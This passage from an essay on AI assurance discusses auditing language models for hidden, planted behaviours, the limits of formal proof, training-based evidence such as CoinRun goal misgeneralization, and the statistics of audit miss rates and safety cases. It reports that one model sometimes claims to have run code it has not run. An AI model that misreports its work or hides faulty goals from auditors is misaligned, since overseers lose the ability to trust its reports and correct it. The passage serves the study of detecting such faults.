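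Recent work offers some hope of a method that works on both kinds. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small share of its adjustable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn to show it everywhere more easily than one that doesn't. In tests with five planted behaviours, this method could separate the faulty models from sound ones when ten prompting attacks could not.

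The method also detected a natural fault. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run, but Kane and colleagues saw no sign of this on their test prompts. When they let 5 per cent of the adjustable weights change, the model reached 64 per cent of the score it reached when all of them could change. The figure was zero for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had not found in the model.

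Auditors can use this method without knowing the trigger region, which addresses the main weakness of sampling, but they have to guess the behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with alternatives in a realistic audit, so nobody knows its miss rate there.

### Proof and its limits

A mathematical proof would be better evidence than any audit, but one obstacle is the size of modern networks. Many networks contain units that output zero when their input is negative (off) and pass it on unchanged when it is positive (on). An exact proof may have to consider every combination of on and off units, and 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰. Proof tools can often rule out huge numbers of combinations at once, but large language models are far too big for existing methods.

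Writing the statement to be proved is a harder problem. A developer could do this for CoinRun, but not for an assistant that is supposed to be honest and respect its users' interests.

Proponents of "Guaranteed Safe AI" want to combine a formal safety specification, a mathematical model of the world and a verifier. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) reply that these cover three of the eight steps in developing a critical system. The other five include finding the hazards and checking that the requirements deal with them. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all modern aircraft failures to mistakes in that check.

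A proof leaves some doubt because the proof tool may contain a bug, the specification may be wrong or incomplete, or the real world may differ from the model. The textbook chapter suggests that an assessor could get the probability of such problems down to about 10⁻³ for a simple channel B. For now, proof is more useful for guards than for the networks they monitor.

### Evidence from the training process

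A model's training method is also evidence about p_f. Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers how many of 100 programs developed to the same objectives would ever fail because of a particular kind of flaw. One could ask the same about training runs. In CoinRun, researchers can train many agents by the same method, place the coins at random and count how many agents ignore them. If 100 agents all went to the coin, the share of agents trained this way that have the wrong goal would be below about 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

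This works because the researchers can create the distinguishing levels and judge the results. But each company has trained only a few frontier models by any one method, and nobody knows for certain which of them have wrong goals. If 50 earlier models had all passed their audits, that would show only that the audits had found no wrong goals. The next model may also be more capable, and greater capability can change which goals training produces.

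Littlewood and Strigini set a demanding standard for such arguments when they criticized the claim that DO-178C guarantees safe software. Defenders of that claim would have to show that most earlier systems reached the target and did so because they followed DO-178C. They could then estimate the chance that the next system will reach it too. For aircraft, this estimate alone would almost certainly leave too high a risk of catastrophe, though testing and operation could reduce that risk. A similar estimate for training methods would rest on far fewer systems and a much shorter history.

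Evidence from training can still lower the prior probability of the fault. Varying the position of the coin removes one known cause, and screening the training data for examples of bad behaviour removes another. Anthropic cautions, however, that misaligned data may be extremely rare, or that there may be no specific data responsible.

### How high the probability can go

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any of this evidence can support a demanding claim, because that would require a full understanding of the system, which they call "seldom feasible for learned behaviours". They object that the safety frameworks they examined rely on weak evidence, such as trying to provoke bad behaviour and then adjusting the model, and compare this to a fox guarding a henhouse. They suggest that existential risks might require a failure rate as low as 10⁻¹².

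The arithmetic of audits supports much of their scepticism, because audits face the same limit as reliability tests. To show at 95 per cent confidence that an audit misses fewer than 20 per cent of faults, researchers would need to catch 14 planted faults out of 14. For an audit that finds nothing to reduce the probability of a fault from 10 per cent to one in a million, it would have to miss fewer than one fault in 100,000. To demonstrate that, researchers would have to catch about 300,000 planted faults in a row. They would also have to show that natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

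Interpretability researchers reply that estimating a miss rate means treating the audit as a black box, whereas someone who understood how a network represents and uses its goals could rule out a whole class of faults without collecting thousands of examples. Engineers became confident in the spacecraft sensor in a similar way. This is sound in principle, but the tools tested so far do not provide that kind of understanding. They have been better at finding particular faults than at showing that none remain.

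Evidence can support more modest claims. Raising p_f from 0.9 to 0.95 or 0.98 could matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to give a model more autonomy, especially if a guard limits what a faulty model can do. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A safety case could present the audits, test results and guards together. To judge its claim that a model has no dangerous goal, reviewers would need to know the audit's miss and false-alarm rates, and what kinds of fault OpenAI had used to measure them.
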